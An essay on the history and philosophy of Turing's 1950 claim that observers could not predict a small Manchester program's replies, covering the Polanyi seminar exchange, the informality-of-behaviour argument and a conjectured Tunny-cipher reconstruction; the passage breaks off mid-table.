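# Turing's claim that a machine's replies need not reveal how it will reply next

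## What Turing claimed about observing a machine

In October 1950, the philosophy journal *Mind* published *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* by the British mathematician Alan Turing. Turing (1950) replaced the question of whether machines can think with a test called the imitation game, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell them apart. In reply to one objection, he described a short program he had put on the University of Manchester's computer that answered one sixteen-figure number with another. He dared anyone to work out from its answers how it would answer a new number. The program was his example of something that certainly obeys laws, although nobody looking at it from outside can find them.

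The claim takes up only a few lines. It depends on the idea of a discrete-state machine, which Turing explains some pages earlier in the article.

### The wheel, the lever and the lamp

A discrete-state machine moves, in Turing's words, "by sudden jumps or clicks from one quite definite state to another". Strictly speaking, no such machine exists, since everything physical moves continuously. A light switch passes through positions between off and on, but for most purposes people can ignore them, just as they can ignore the intermediate states of a computer's parts.

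Turing's example is a wheel that clicks round through 120 degrees once a second, so it has three positions. A lever outside the machine can stop the wheel. A lamp lights in one of the positions, and an onlooker sees only the lamp. A small table can describe the whole machine, with q1, q2 and q3 standing for the positions.

| Position now | Next position if the lever leaves the wheel free | Next position if the lever holds the wheel | Lamp |
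|---|---|---|---|
| q1 | q2 | q1 | off |
| q2 | q3 | q2 | off |
| q3 | q1 | q3 | on |

Such a list, which gives the next state and the output for each state and input, is called a transition table. Anyone who has the table and knows where the wheel is and what will happen to the lever can work out everything the machine will do. Suppose the wheel starts at q1, and the lever leaves it free for two seconds, holds it for one, then frees it for another. The wheel moves to q2, then to q3, stays there for a second, and then moves to q1. The lamp is correspondingly off, on, on and off. Every machine with a finite number of states has such a table, though the table may be very long.

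Turing compared this with the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace's idea that a complete description of the universe at one moment, with the position and velocity of every particle, would be enough to predict all its later states. Turing thought prediction was rather more practical for his machines than for the universe. In the universe tiny errors grow, so shifting one electron by a billionth of a centimetre might decide whether an avalanche kills a man a year later. He wrote that discrete-state machines do not behave like this, and that even with real, physical machines, reasonably accurate knowledge of the state now gives reasonably accurate knowledge of it any number of steps later.

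Longo objects to that last remark in *Laplace, Turing and the "imitation game" impossible geometry*. He agrees that a discrete-state machine is Laplacian, because its program and data are exact, but he thinks Turing was wrong about approximate knowledge. His counterexample is the rule that turns a number x between 0 and 1 into 4x(1 − x), applied repeatedly. If a computer starts from two values that differ by only 10^-15, the two sequences end up as far apart as the range allows in fewer than fifty steps. Turing was speaking of physical machines, however, and may have meant only that a rough measurement of a voltage is enough to tell which of its definite states a component is in, which is true. But Longo's point is the one that matters for someone trying to reconstruct a machine from outside, because getting a single digit of the store's contents wrong may make all the predicted replies wrong.

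Computers have far more states than the wheel. Turing put the number for the Manchester machine at about 2^165,000, or roughly 1 followed by 50,000 zeros. He called the base-two logarithm of a machine's number of states its "storage capacity", which is about 165,000 for the Manchester machine and about 1.6 for the wheel. For comparison, he imagined a clerk with 100 sheets of paper, each with room for 50 lines of 30 decimal digits. The sheets can be filled in 10^150,000 ways, which is about the number of states of three Manchester machines put together.

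The figure for Manchester was too high. It evidently counts 64 magnetic tracks of 2,560 binary digits each. In *The Pilot Machine*, an appendix to the programmers' handbook he wrote for the computer's successor, Turing recorded that the coding allowed for 64 tracks but that never more than 30 were in working order. Counting only those would at least halve the exponent, but the argument would still hold, because nobody could write out a table with 2^80,000 columns either. In practice, having a computer's table means having its program and the initial contents of its store, and following the instructions one at a time. Turing pointed out that another computer can follow them if it is large and fast enough.

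### The challenge

Turing issues the challenge in the eighth of his nine replies to objections. He first supposes, for the sake of argument, that people could be sure of finding laws of behaviour wherever such laws exist. It should then be possible to observe any discrete-state machine and learn enough to predict it, "within a reasonable time, say a thousand years". But he says this "does not seem to be the case", and offers his program as the reason. The program uses "only 1000 units of storage". When given a sixteen-figure number, the machine replies with another within two seconds. Turing would "defy anyone to learn from these replies" enough about the program "to be able to predict any replies to untried values".

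The thousand years is Turing's generous example of a reasonable time, and it belongs to the supposition he rejects. He did not estimate how long his own program would remain unpredictable. He also offered no proof. His phrase "does not seem" expresses a strong expectation, and the article does not include the program.

The size of Turing's program depends on what he meant by its 1,000 units of storage. *Turing's Wager?* (Copeland and Proudfoot, 2023) takes a unit to be one line of the computer's electronic store, which held forty binary digits, so that the program had 40,000 digits. Turing's usage elsewhere suggests a much smaller program. His article in effect measures storage capacity in binary digits, and so does *The Forms of Storage Used*, another part of the handbook, when he gives the size of the successor's store. The pilot machine's electronic store had only 128 lines, so most of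 a 1,000-line program would have had to be kept on the magnetic tracks. If a unit is one binary digit, the program took up 25 lines, enough for fifty instructions at two to a line, or fewer if it also needed working space. Turing mentions in the same article that he wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so on this reading the program may have taken him about a day to write.

"Sixteen figure" is ambiguous too. Copeland and Proudfoot use sixteen binary digits when they illustrate how such a program might encipher a message. There are only 65,536 numbers of that length, so at two seconds each an observer could try them all in about 36 hours. If the program always gave the same reply to the same number, there would then be no untried values left to predict. Trying all 10^16 numbers of sixteen decimal digits would take more than 600 million years, and a thousand years of uninterrupted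 questioning would cover fewer than two in every million. Decimal figures therefore make better sense of the challenge, at least for a program that does not change its replies. But the two seconds would then have to be the time for the calculation alone, because the pilot machine took 150 milliseconds to read or punch a character, as Turing noted in the handbook. Sixteen decimal figures, punched one to a character, needed 2.4 seconds to go in and another 2.4 seconds to come out.

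### Running a program, inferring it, and finding a shortcut

In the same article, Turing claims that a discrete-state machine is always predictable and that nobody could predict a particular one. These claims are compatible because they assume the predictor has different information. In section 5, the predictor knows the machine's transition table and initial state. In section 6, the predictor has only a record of the numbers given to the machine and its replies, and cannot see its program or internal state. Longo therefore describes the unpredictability that Turing allowed to discrete-state machines as practical rather than a matter of mathematical principle.

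If the wheel in Turing's example is hidden, leaving only the lever and the lamp visible, an onlooker who sees the lamp off cannot tell whether the wheel is at q1 or q2. If the lever is holding it there, the lamp will stay off however long anyone watches. Someone who also had the table and the starting position could work out the wheel's position. In his description of computers, Turing also says that watching a machine does not normally reveal whether it contains a random element, since a program that takes its choices from the digits of π produces a similar effect.

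People use the word "predict" for at least three tasks here, and they often switch from one to another in the middle of an argument.

Running a known program means carrying out its instructions on its input. This is the prediction in section 5. It requires patience but no insight, and for the Manchester program it would not require much patience. Most instructions took 1.8 milliseconds, so Copeland and Proudfoot calculate that the machine could carry out about a thousand in two seconds. A careful clerk with the program on paper could carry out the same steps by hand.

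Turing's challenge is to infer an unknown program from a record of its inputs and replies. Strictly, he asks only for correct predictions of its later replies, so the observer does not need to recover the program's text. Two programs can differ in every instruction and still give the same reply to every input, and an observer who found either one would meet the challenge.

Finding a shortcut means starting with a known program and getting its result in fewer steps than the program takes. This is easy with the wheel. If it starts at q1 and the lever never touches it, it will be at q2 after a million clicks, because a million divided by three leaves a remainder of one. Some processes may have no such shortcut, a property called computational irreducibility. Turing touches on something close to this in his reply to another objection, that machines can never surprise anyone. He attributes that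 objection to the false assumption that a mind that grasps a fact grasps all its consequences at once. He wrote that machines often surprised him, largely because he had not calculated enough to know what to expect.

Someone who knows the program can still have that kind of surprise, but only until the calculation is done. The observer in Turing's challenge is uncertain because they don't know the program. If they had it and two seconds on the machine, they could find the next reply, whether or not a shortcut to it exists.

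### What the wording leaves open

Turing wrote the challenge as a dare in a philosophical article and did not state it as precisely as a mathematical theorem, so his words fit several quite different claims.

Turing does not say who picks the numbers given to the program. "Observation" suggests someone who watches the machine, but "untried values" suggests someone who tries inputs. The difference can be large, because an observer who may work the lever can hold the wheel still, release it and see what the lamp does, while one who may only watch depends on whoever is at the lever. Likewise, an observer who can choose the program's inputs can enter 0, then 1, then 2, and look for a pattern that an arbitrary collection of numbers would hide.

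He also does not say whether the program has a memory. A memoryless program gives the same reply to the same number every time. The phrase "untried values" fits such a program best, since only its replies to untried values are in doubt. Copeland and Proudfoot think the program may have simulated a cipher machine with rotating wheels. In the machine they describe, the wheels step forward with each input, so the same number could get a different reply the second time. An observer who only tabulated replies could not predict those of such a program, even if its numbers had only sixteen binary digits. But then the reply to a value already tried would be as hard to predict as the reply to an untried one, so it is a little odd that Turing singled out the untried values.

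"Any replies" can mean every reply or even a single one. If the observer must predict every reply correctly, it is easy to write a program that meets the challenge. The program could return each number unchanged except for one secret number, and an observer might question it for centuries, predict correctly every time and still not know about the exception. Such a program would hardly impress anyone who doubted Turing's point. The claim becomes interesting if the observer cannot count on predicting even one new reply correctly.

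A related question is how accurate the observer's predictions must be. A blind guess at a reply of sixteen decimal digits succeeds once in 10^16 attempts, so an observer who was right once in a thousand attempts would have learned a great deal about the program. So would one who could always predict the last digit but no others. Turing's sentence leaves it unclear whether either observer would have met the challenge.

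Finally, the claim depends on how much calculation the observer can do. On the smaller reading of the program's size, 1,000 binary digits, an observer who knew how the Manchester computer obeyed its instructions and could calculate without limit might go through all 2^1,000 possible contents of that space and throw out each one that disagreed with the replies so far. Turing's mention of a reasonable time rules out this sort of observer, but a limit in years does not fix an amount of work. The Manchester machine would have obeyed about 2 × 10^13 instructions in a thousand years, and a processor that obeys a billion a second gets through as many in about five hours. Since 2^1,000 is about 10^301, going through the programs one by one is hopeless at either speed, and an observer would need a better method to succeed.

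## The argument the claim was meant to support

Turing was already using the idea of an undiscoverable program in his arguments a year before his article appeared. On 27 October 1949 the philosophy department at the University of Manchester held a discussion on the mind and the computing machine, organised by Dorothy Emmet, a professor of philosophy. Those present included the mathematician Max Newman, the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, the zoologist J. Z. Young and Michael Polanyi, who had moved from chemistry to social studies the year before. In *Discussion on the Mind and the Computing Machine, 27 October 1949*, Hodges describes the surviving typescript as the record of a discussion that helped prompt Turing's article.

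The typescript, later published as *The Mind and the Computing Machine*, by Turing and others, summarizes each speech in a line or two, so little can be concluded from its exact wording. Copeland and Proudfoot name the Manchester philosopher Wolfe Mays as the note-taker, while Blum (2010), in *Michael Polanyi*, attributes the notes only to an anonymous member of the department.

### The exchange with Polanyi

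Young complained at the seminar that nobody knew what to measure in the brain. He said that physiologists, unlike the makers of the mechanical brain, start with a system they did not make. Newman suggested also studying a calculating machine from the outside to work out how it was designed, since the same methods might work on brains. Someone whose name the note-taker missed replied that one could apply impulses to the machine and see what happened. So the seminar had already come close to the idea of a sealed machine, whose inputs and replies an observer can see but whose program and internal state are hidden.

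Turing later said that a machine may act according to two different sets of rules, which he wanted to keep separate. When he does an addition sum on the blackboard, he consciously follows a method while his nerve cells work in a way he is unaware of. Polanyi took him to be suggesting that one could ultimately specify everything the mind does, including its grasp of meaning, and objected that a mind, unlike a machine, cannot be fully specified.

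Turing replied that people call the mind unspecifiable only because nobody has specified it yet. He said that it would be impossible to find the program put into "quite a simple machine", and that people are in the same position with the brain. The typescript is faint at this point, but Hodges confirms that Turing concluded that the unspecifiability of the mind does not follow. Someone asked a little later for clarification of the remark about undiscoverable programs, but the notes contain no answer, and the talk turned to memory.

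Copeland and Proudfoot read the simple machine as a counterexample to Polanyi. Investigators could not specify its program, but the program had a specification, which Turing knew. The counterexample depends on separating two senses of "specifiable", since the person who writes a program can set it out in full while an observer may be unable to recover it from the machine's behaviour.

The 1949 claim also differs from the one in the 1950 article. At the seminar Turing spoke of finding the program, and in the article he spoke of predicting its replies. The 1949 version is easier to defend, because different programs can give the same replies to every input, and questioning could not then show which of them was in the machine.

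### Why Polanyi thought the mind unspecifiable

Polanyi had set out his position in notes dated 13 September 1949, which Blum has published. He assumes that a computing machine can do exactly what a formal procedure can do, which is to handle symbols by exact rules and produce results such as "A is a proof of B". He then looks for things minds can do that formal procedures cannot.

Polanyi's main argument draws on the logician Kurt Gödel, who had shown that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some arithmetical statements neither provable nor disprovable. Polanyi points out that a mathematician who reflects on the proof will accept such a statement as true, add it to the axioms, and repeat the process with the larger set, without end. He considers this a way of discovering truths that nobody can reduce to rules, and calls the argument conclusive. He adds a similar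 argument based on Alfred Tarski's proof that no consistent formal language can contain a word for "true" that applies to its own sentences. Polanyi says that people, by contrast, can always reflect on whether what they have just said is true.

Someone wrote objections on the typescript of these notes, and Blum thinks the handwriting could be Turing's. The annotator answered the claim that nobody can formalise Gödel's process by writing that we can formalise the meta-language, the richer language in which mathematicians discuss the original one. Polanyi also says that our minds are not limited as formal languages are, and the annotator replied, "But they are. Otherwise we get into the paradoxes."

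Newman made a related objection at the start of the seminar, that a definite rule produces Gödel's statements, so a machine can produce them too. He was right, and a machine could also keep adding them to its axioms, as Polanyi's mathematician does. The rule gives a machine no assurance that the axioms are consistent, but it is doubtful that mathematicians have a general way of getting that assurance either. Turing remarked in his article that people had only asserted, without proof, that the human intellect is free of these limits.

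Polanyi also argued from the law. France and Switzerland had tried to bind judges strictly to legal codes, but a system of interpretations grew up around the codes anyway. He thought this was inevitable, because a rule does not settle which cases fall under it, and a further rule would itself need applying. He quoted Immanuel Kant's view that judgement is a talent people can practise but cannot be taught, and inferred that nobody could build it into a machine. He said scientists need the same talent, because no formal criteria separate the empirical conclusions they accept from those they reject.

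Polanyi returned to the subject in *Personal Knowledge* (1958). In the passages Blum quotes, he said that a formal system works as a system of deduction only because someone recognises its symbols, understands its axioms as asserting something and accepts its proofs as demonstrating something. He called these acts the system's semantic functions. He thought formalisation could reasonably reduce their number, but that trying to remove the person altogether was nonsensical. He held that even a machine is a machine only for someone who relies on it for some purpose.

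Polanyi thought that anyone who accepts a specification performs acts of understanding that the specification leaves out, and that a longer specification would need further acts of the same kind. His objection was therefore stronger than the claim that nobody had yet specified the mind. Turing's simple machine does not answer this objection. At the seminar, Polanyi told Turing that empirical methods cannot decide logical problems. In a 2000 comment quoted by Blum, Mays thought Turing was identifying the mind with the brain, whereas Polanyi had called only the mind unspecifiable.

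That defence of Polanyi is not quite complete, because his notes end with a claim about the brain. He says that either the brain works as a machine and does not determine the mind, or it determines the mind and follows laws that are so far inconceivable. But he bases this claim on his arguments about formal systems and judgement, which the simple machine does not affect. Turing's reply works against the argument that, since scientists have looked for the mind's program and failed to find it, the mind has none.

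### From rules of conduct to laws of behaviour

The eighth objection in Turing's article, which he calls the argument from informality of behaviour, resembles Polanyi's point about judges, though Turing doesn't attribute it to anyone. He doubts that people ever word the argument quite as he does, but he believes they use it.

Turing starts with traffic lights. A driver may have a rule to stop at red and go at green, and then come to a set of lights that shows both because of a fault. Stopping may seem safest, but that decision may cause some further difficulty later. Turing agrees that it appears impossible to provide rules for every eventuality, even for those that arise from traffic lights.

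1. If each person had a definite set of rules of conduct by which to regulate his life, he would be no better than a machine.
2. There are no such rules.
3. So people cannot be machines.

Someone can accept both premises and still reject the conclusion, because step 1 gives one way of being a machine and does not rule out others. The same reasoning would show that a dog is not an animal, since every cat is an animal and a dog is not a cat. Turing is right that the conclusion does not follow, but he calls the mistake an undistributed middle. Strictly, that is a different fallacy, in which the premises share a term but neither covers everything the term applies to. Logicians now call the mistake in this argument denying the antecedent.

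The argument would be valid if it also assumed that every machine has a complete set of rules of conduct. Nobody would accept that premise, because by rules of conduct Turing means precepts that a person can be conscious of and act on, such as stopping at red lights, and the wheel in his own example has none. He suspects that people find the argument convincing because they confuse rules of conduct with laws of behaviour. These are laws of nature as they apply to a person's body, such as that a man will squeak if you pinch him, and they hold whether or not anyone knows them. Turing drew a similar distinction at the seminar between the method he uses on the blackboard and the working of his nerve cells.

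For laws of behaviour, Turing accepts the missing premise. He believes that anything regulated by such laws is some sort of machine, and that any such machine is regulated by such laws. The argument becomes:

1. People are machines of some sort if, and only if, complete laws of behaviour regulate their lives.
2. There are no such laws.
3. So people are not machines.

Copeland and Proudfoot note that this version is plainly valid. It is valid because of the half of step 1 that the original lacked, that if people were machines there would be laws.

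But step 2 is now much harder to establish. Drivers know from their own experience that they carry no rule for every combination of lights. They have no comparable experience of their bodies being free of law, since a law of nature can govern a nerve cell without its owner noticing. Turing therefore attacks step 2. Scientific observation is the only way we know of finding such laws, he says, and there are no circumstances in which we could say that we had searched enough. Anyone who wants to say so needs another argument:

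1. If complete laws of behaviour existed, we could be sure of finding them.
2. We have not found them.
3. So there are none.

Turing uses the Manchester program against the first of these steps. A discrete-state machine certainly has complete laws, because a transition table describes everything it does. If people could be sure of finding those laws by observation, they could predict any such machine, but Turing thinks they could not predict his program this way. If he is right, a long search can fail to find complete laws that exist, so a failed search does not show that there are none.

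### What one counterexample can do

A single exception is enough to refute a claim that something always happens. Turing's reply therefore works if the program is as opaque as he says, but it removes only one reason for believing that people are not machines. There may still be no complete laws of human behaviour. Turing knew this, and wrote towards the end of the article that he had no very convincing positive arguments for his views. If he had, he said, he would not have taken such pains to point out the fallacies in other people's views.

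Turing gives no proof that his program is unpredictable, and if someone had learned to predict it a week later, he would have needed another example. But the logical point doesn't require a program that opaque. Consider a program that returns every sixteen-digit number unchanged except for one secret number. It has complete laws, yet simple arithmetic proves that an observer would almost certainly not find them all in a thousand years. A doubter would object that the observer had found the law for practical purposes, and that nobody has come nearly as close with people. That objection doesn't apply to Turing's program if its replies really do reveal nothing about how it will reply next.

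The doubter can also make a weaker claim, that the failure to find complete laws of human behaviour makes their existence less likely. Suppose someone thinks there is an even chance that such laws exist, and a nine in ten chance that scientists would have found them by now if they did. Since scientists have not found them, that person should lower the probability that they exist from a half to one in eleven. If the chance of finding them were only one in a hundred, the probability would hardly fall. Turing's program shows that the chance of finding laws is very low for some machines, but it does not establish the chance for people, who are partly predictable, as the pinched man shows, and whom nobody designed to baffle observers.

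The program also does not fully answer the argument, because Turing's observer sees only the replies, while the opponent's claim is about scientific observation, which can include looking inside. An engineer allowed to open the Manchester computer could have read the program from its store and predicted every reply by following the instructions. A more careful opponent might therefore say that investigators can find complete laws if they may examine the parts as well as the behaviour. The program is not a counterexample to that claim. Turing said at the seminar that we are in the same position with the brain as with the simple machine. This was a fair description of neurology in 1949, when Jefferson said that nobody had any idea where the brain kept its memories, but the position could change as instruments improved. Even so, investigators who have not yet looked at all the parts cannot claim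 to have searched enough.

### Physical laws and instructions for a computer

Hubert Dreyfus, an American philosopher who criticised early research on artificial intelligence, objected to the step from rules to laws. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) he argued that a physical law governing a body is not a rule that a computer could follow to act intelligently. The laws of mechanics govern a cyclist's balance whether or not she knows them, but they do not cover traffic, where she is going or why she should brake. If people are machines only in the sense that their bodies obey physics, a falling stone is a machine too. Turing was defending the idea that a suitably programmed computer could do well in the imitation game. On Dreyfus's view, that would require rules of a kind Turing had just agreed that people do not have.

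The best reply uses an argument from Turing's radio talk *Can digital computers think?* (1951). A computer can replace any calculating machine if it is programmed to work out what that machine would do and print the same answers. Turing adds that if brains are a sort of machine, a computer could imitate them in the same way. The rules in such a program would be laws of behaviour, since it would apply physical laws to a description of a person's brain, step by step. None of its instructions would specify what a sensible person should do, but its typed answers would be as sensible as those of the person whose brain it imitated.

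Turing admitted in the talk that this depends on several assumptions. The brain's behavior must be predictable by calculation in principle, which the physicist Arthur Eddington had denied because of the indeterminacy of quantum mechanics. The computer would need enough speed, and probably at least a hundred times the storage of the Manchester machine. Nobody knew what to put in the program. Turing compared writing the program to writing about family life on Mars while on a desert island, with too little paper and no idea what to write.

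Another difficulty is that, as Turing says, the nervous system is certainly not a discrete-state machine, because a small error about the size of a nerve impulse may make a large difference to what follows. A digital computer could not predict exactly what a continuous machine would do, but he thinks it could give the right sort of answer. For example, if asked for the value of π, it could choose at random among 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16 with suitable probabilities, and an interrogator would find it very difficult to tell it from a slightly inaccurate continuous machine. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*, it is doubtful that such considerations show that a discrete machine could pass wherever a continuous one could. One example about π is also weak support for a conclusion about conversation.

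Even so, Dreyfus's objection does not save the informality argument. That argument concludes that people cannot be machines, and the possibility of calculating a person's behaviour from physical laws is enough to block it, however impractical the calculation. The objection is stronger against a programmer who hopes to write rules for acting intelligently in every situation. Turing instead wanted to write a fairly simple program corresponding to a child's mind and teach it, and he expected its teacher to be largely ignorant of what was going on inside.

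In *Can Machines Think?*, an early reply to Turing's article, Mays does not discuss the informality argument, but some of his criticisms bear on it. He objects that Turing mixes a physical language of valves and circuits with a psychological language of deciding, obeying and enjoying. Mays thinks statements in one are at best statistically related to statements in the other. If so, a complete set of laws about someone's body would not amount to laws about their decisions, and Turing changes the subject when he substitutes laws for rules. But this does not make the original argument valid. It means that someone who thinks people are more than machines must argue from what decisions are like, as Polanyi did, and cannot draw support from the absence of known physical laws.

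Mays also insists that what matters is how a machine gets its result. A man who picks the Derby winner by sticking a pin in a newspaper has shown no judgement of horses. This is a reasonable objection to treating success in the imitation game as thinking. It also fits with Turing's claim about his program, since an observer who has only the replies may be unable to discover how the machine produced them.

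### Randomness, surprise and free will

Turing made three other remarks about what people can tell from a machine's behaviour. One is that a machine can appear to have a random element when it takes its choices from the digits of π. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Turing* explains that a finite table of instructions can produce the whole infinite decimal expansion of π, although almost all infinite decimals have no such table. A machine that prints the digits is therefore completely governed by law, even though it doesn't appear to be.

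The Manchester program is supposed to show that people may fail to find laws that exist. The π example also supports the reply to the informality argument, by showing that behaviour may look like chance when it follows a simple law. It is the weaker example, though, because an observer who thought of π could confirm the guess from a few dozen digits. Repeating a question can also help, because a machine that chooses its replies at random will eventually answer the same number in two ways, which a memoryless program never does. But a program that works its way along the digits of π would also vary its replies, so this test cannot distinguish it from a random one.

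The remark about surprise answers the objection that a machine can never take us by surprise, a variant of one that Turing takes from Ada Lovelace. In the 1840s she wrote that the Analytical Engine, a computer planned by Charles Babbage, had no pretensions to originate anything and could do whatever people knew how to order it to perform. Turing replied with examples of machines surprising him, largely because he had calculated in a hurry and taken risks, such as assuming that two voltages were equal. Jefferson was unimpressed by this kind of example. In a lecture in February 1952, according to notes from Polanyi's papers that Blum prints, he said that people surprised by a machine always feel they might have thought of the result in advance and had merely overlooked it.

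They disagreed about what to make of such cases. Turing said in *Can Digital Computers Think?* that people who give a machine its orders need not know what the consequences will be, any more than someone who plants a seed needs to understand germination. If a program did something interesting that its author had not anticipated, he was inclined to say that the machine had originated something. Whoever was right about originality, these surprises are poor evidence that an outsider cannot discover a program, because the person surprised usually has it already. By contrast, Turing expected the teacher of a learning machine to be able to predict the pupil's behaviour to some extent without knowing much about its inner workings.

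The radio talk also discusses free will. Turing says that behaving like a brain seems to involve free will, yet a programmed computer is completely determined. He suggests two ways to reconcile these. The feeling of free will may be an illusion, or people may really have free will although nothing in their behaviour reveals it, in which case a machine that imitates them is a mere sham. He does not know how anyone could decide between the two, but in either case the machine must appear to have free will. Its designer could make its behaviour depend on something like a roulette wheel or a supply of radium. Turing thinks this is unnecessary, because it is "not difficult" to design machines that look quite random to anyone who does not know how they are made.

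That claim is milder than the one in his article, because Turing here requires only that the behaviour look random. Behaviour can look random to a casual observer even when a persistent one could learn to predict it. Looking random is also not much like looking free. People usually take someone to be acting freely when they can see reasons in what the person does, and they would find a man who settled everything by roulette odd rather than free. Turing concedes that a random element does not solve the main problem of programming a machine to imitate a brain. But if he is right about how easy such machines are to build, his remark does establish that unpredictability to an outsider is no sign that a machine, or a person, is free of determining laws.

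## What is known about the Manchester program

Nobody has published a listing of the program whose replies Turing defied others to predict. According to Copeland and Proudfoot, the program appears only twice in the declassified record, in the notes of the 1949 seminar and in the 1950 article.

### Two mentions and no listing

The two mentions may refer to different programs. The notes of Turing's remarks at the seminar contain no figures and no statement that he had written the program. A year later he described a particular program on a particular computer. Copeland and Proudfoot treat the two as the same program, which is reasonable because Turing used both to make the same point, but in October 1949 he may have had only the idea.

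The programmers' handbook adds nothing to what is known about the unpredictable program. In its appendix on the pilot machine, Turing described only the programs that people had used many times and not replaced, which he thought were probably less than a quarter of those written. He wrote that some of the others needed a more reliable machine, and some were "just rather useless, or even not right". He listed three full-scale problems that had been run on the machine: a search for large primes, a test of the Riemann hypothesis about the distribution of primes, and a calculation of the paths of light rays through a set of lenses. The unpredictable program is not among them, but a small demonstration would not have belonged there.

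Historians know much more about the two programs on primes. Booker's *Turing and the Primes* dates the search to the summer of 1949 and the work on the Riemann hypothesis to June 1950. The search tested numbers that are one less than a power of two. Turing gave the limit on the exponents as 353 in the handbook but as 433 in a 1952 letter, which may include later runs. Still, if his figures for a well-documented program vary this much, it is risky to deduce how an undocumented one worked from the exact wording of one or two sentences.

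Neither mention refers to anyone taking up the challenge. According to Booker, the machine had a working life of 18 months, which left little time to try. If it had spent all that time answering a question every two seconds, it would have produced about 24 million replies. To continue after that, an observer would have needed Turing to put the program on another computer.

Without a listing, nobody can test whether Turing was right about his own program. Nobody can tell whether the program was memoryless either, or whether it ever gave two different numbers the same reply, which a program for enciphering messages must not do if the recipient is to read them. Anyone can write a new program that fits his description and try to predict its replies, but the result would apply only to the new program. Copeland and Proudfoot think the details will probably never come out. Classified papers might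 contain them, but they consider this unlikely.

### A simulated cipher machine

Copeland and Proudfoot suggest that the program imitated one of the wheel-based cipher machines of the Second World War. Such a machine also replies to one number with another, and its designers try to prevent outsiders from working out how. They develop the example of a German machine, codenamed Tunny by the British, that enciphered teleprinter messages between Berlin and generals in the field. Copeland writes in *Colossus* that the British first intercepted Tunny messages in June 1941 and first read current ones in July 1942. Turing devised the first systematic method of breaking them.

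Teleprinters represented each character by five binary digits. The letter I, for example, was 01101. For each letter, Tunny generated five more digits, called the key, and added them to the letter's digits. It added each pair of digits without carrying, so 1 + 1 gave 0.

The key came from wheels with pins around their rims. An operator set each pin to stick out or not. As a wheel turned, an electrical contact read a 1 from a pin that stuck out and a 0 from one that did not. The version of the machine that Copeland and Proudfoot have in mind had ten wheels in two groups of five. Each group supplied five digits, and the machine added the two sets together to make the key.

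Suppose the first group is 10110 and the second is 10010. Their sum, 00100, is the key. Adding the key to 01101, the letter I, gives 01001, the letter L. A receiving machine with the same pin settings and wheel positions generates the same key, and adding it to L gives I again.

Every wheel then moves on by one pin, so the next letter usually meets a different key. The wheels have 41, 31, 29, 26, 23, 43, 47, 51, 53 and 59 pins. No two of these numbers share a factor, so it takes about 7.1 × 10^15 steps for all ten wheels to return to their starting positions together. Nobody could wait that long for the key to repeat, although a long cycle does not by itself make a machine hard to predict.

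The machine that the Germans used had two more wheels, which made one of the groups move irregularly. They presumably thought this would improve security, but it introduced the weakness that the British exploited. Two of Turing's wartime colleagues, Jack Good and Donald Michie, later argued that the ten-wheel form would have been far more secure, though this does not establish whether it could have withstood an observer who was free to question it.

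Some of the evidence for the reconstruction comes from Turing's employment. After the war, he and others who worked closely with the Manchester computer were consultants for GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. Good, who had helped design the computer's first prototype, joined GCHQ full-time in 1948. The agency sent a group to the inauguration of the pilot machine's successor and installed a computer of the same type at its own headquarters.

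There is also evidence from the hardware. Turing and Newman had the engineers include cryptological facilities, such as operations for differencing, a technique that came from Turing's attack on Tunny. Copeland and Proudfoot base this on a 1997 interview with the engineer Tom Kilburn and a 1949 report on the design of the successor, so the pilot machine may not have had all of these facilities. But one of the 32 functions that Turing lists for the pilot machine performs the same kind of addition as Tunny, on a whole line of the store at once. Programmers have many other uses for that operation, so it is only weak evidence of a cipher.

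Copeland and Proudfoot check that the simulation would fit. The ten wheels have 403 pins in total, so their settings take up 403 binary digits, and the program could run about a thousand instructions in two seconds.

All this makes a cipher plausible, since Turing had the knowledge, a client who would have been interested, and a suitable computer. It is weaker evidence that the cipher used wheels. Hodges, in *Alan Turing: the logical and physical basis of computing*, mentions that before the war Turing built electrical relay machinery to multiply binary numbers, specifically for an advanced cipher system. The Manchester machine also had a multiplier, which took about 21 milliseconds on average, so it could do more than ninety multiplications in two seconds. A program that multiplied the number it was given by a secret constant, threw away some of the digits and repeated this a few dozen times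 would fit the article equally well. It would be memoryless and could be very short. No document supports this version either, and Copeland and Proudfoot acknowledge that theirs is speculation.

### A thousand units of storage

Copeland and Proudfoot take a unit to be a forty-digit line. On that reading, the program has more than 39,000 binary digits left for instructions and working space after storing the wheel settings.

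The computer probably could not have spared 1,000 lines for the program. Turing's article appeared in October 1950 and the successor arrived in 1951, so the program must have run on the pilot machine. That machine had 128 lines in its electronic tubes and 64 on each magnetic track, but Turing wrote that no more than fifteen tracks were in working order until the very end of its life. A program of 1,000 lines would have filled more than nine-tenths of the resulting 1,088 lines. Even with the thirty tracks that worked at the end, it would have filled about half the store, so Turing is unlikely to have written that such a program used "only" 1,000 units.

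The machine's speed is a further difficulty. A line held two instructions, so 1,000 lines could hold 2,000, but the machine could have obeyed at most about 1,100 in two seconds. Transfers from the magnetic tracks would have lowered that number, because each took about 60 milliseconds. Most of a program that size would therefore have had to be tables of data, or instructions not used in producing a given reply.

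If a unit is one binary digit, as the rest of Turing's article suggests, these problems disappear, because the program would have fitted into 25 lines of the electronic store. It would not have needed the magnetic tracks while it ran.

But then the ten-wheel machine hardly fits. The pins take up 403 digits, which leaves 597, enough for 29 instructions of twenty digits each. There might be room for fewer in practice, because six of the wheels have more than forty pins and would run over into a second line. With two lines for each of those and one for each of the others, the wheels take up sixteen lines, and the remaining nine hold eighteen instructions. That is very few for turning ten wheels of different lengths, combining their output and adding the result to the input. Turing could have packed the wheels more tightly or used fewer of them, but 1,000 binary digits still suit a short piece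 of arithmetic better than a simulation of Tunny.

A unit might also have been twenty digits, the length of one instruction. Our Computer Heritage, a record of early British computers, gives the capacity of the successor's magnetic drum in words of this length. The program would then have taken 500 lines, a little under half of the store that the pilot machine had for most of its life. A wheel cipher would fit easily, although "only" would still be a slightly odd word for that much storage.

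### What sixteen figures could mean

Turing's sixteen figures could be binary digits, decimal digits or teleprinter characters. The last is possible because people at Manchester used the 32 characters of the teleprinter code as digits in base 32. Turing did not work out how long trying every input would take. The table gives these times, calculated from his two seconds per reply and assuming that the questioning never stops and that the program is memoryless.

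| What a figure is | Possible inputs | Time to try them all | Share tried in a thousand years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary digit | 65,536 | 36 hours | all |
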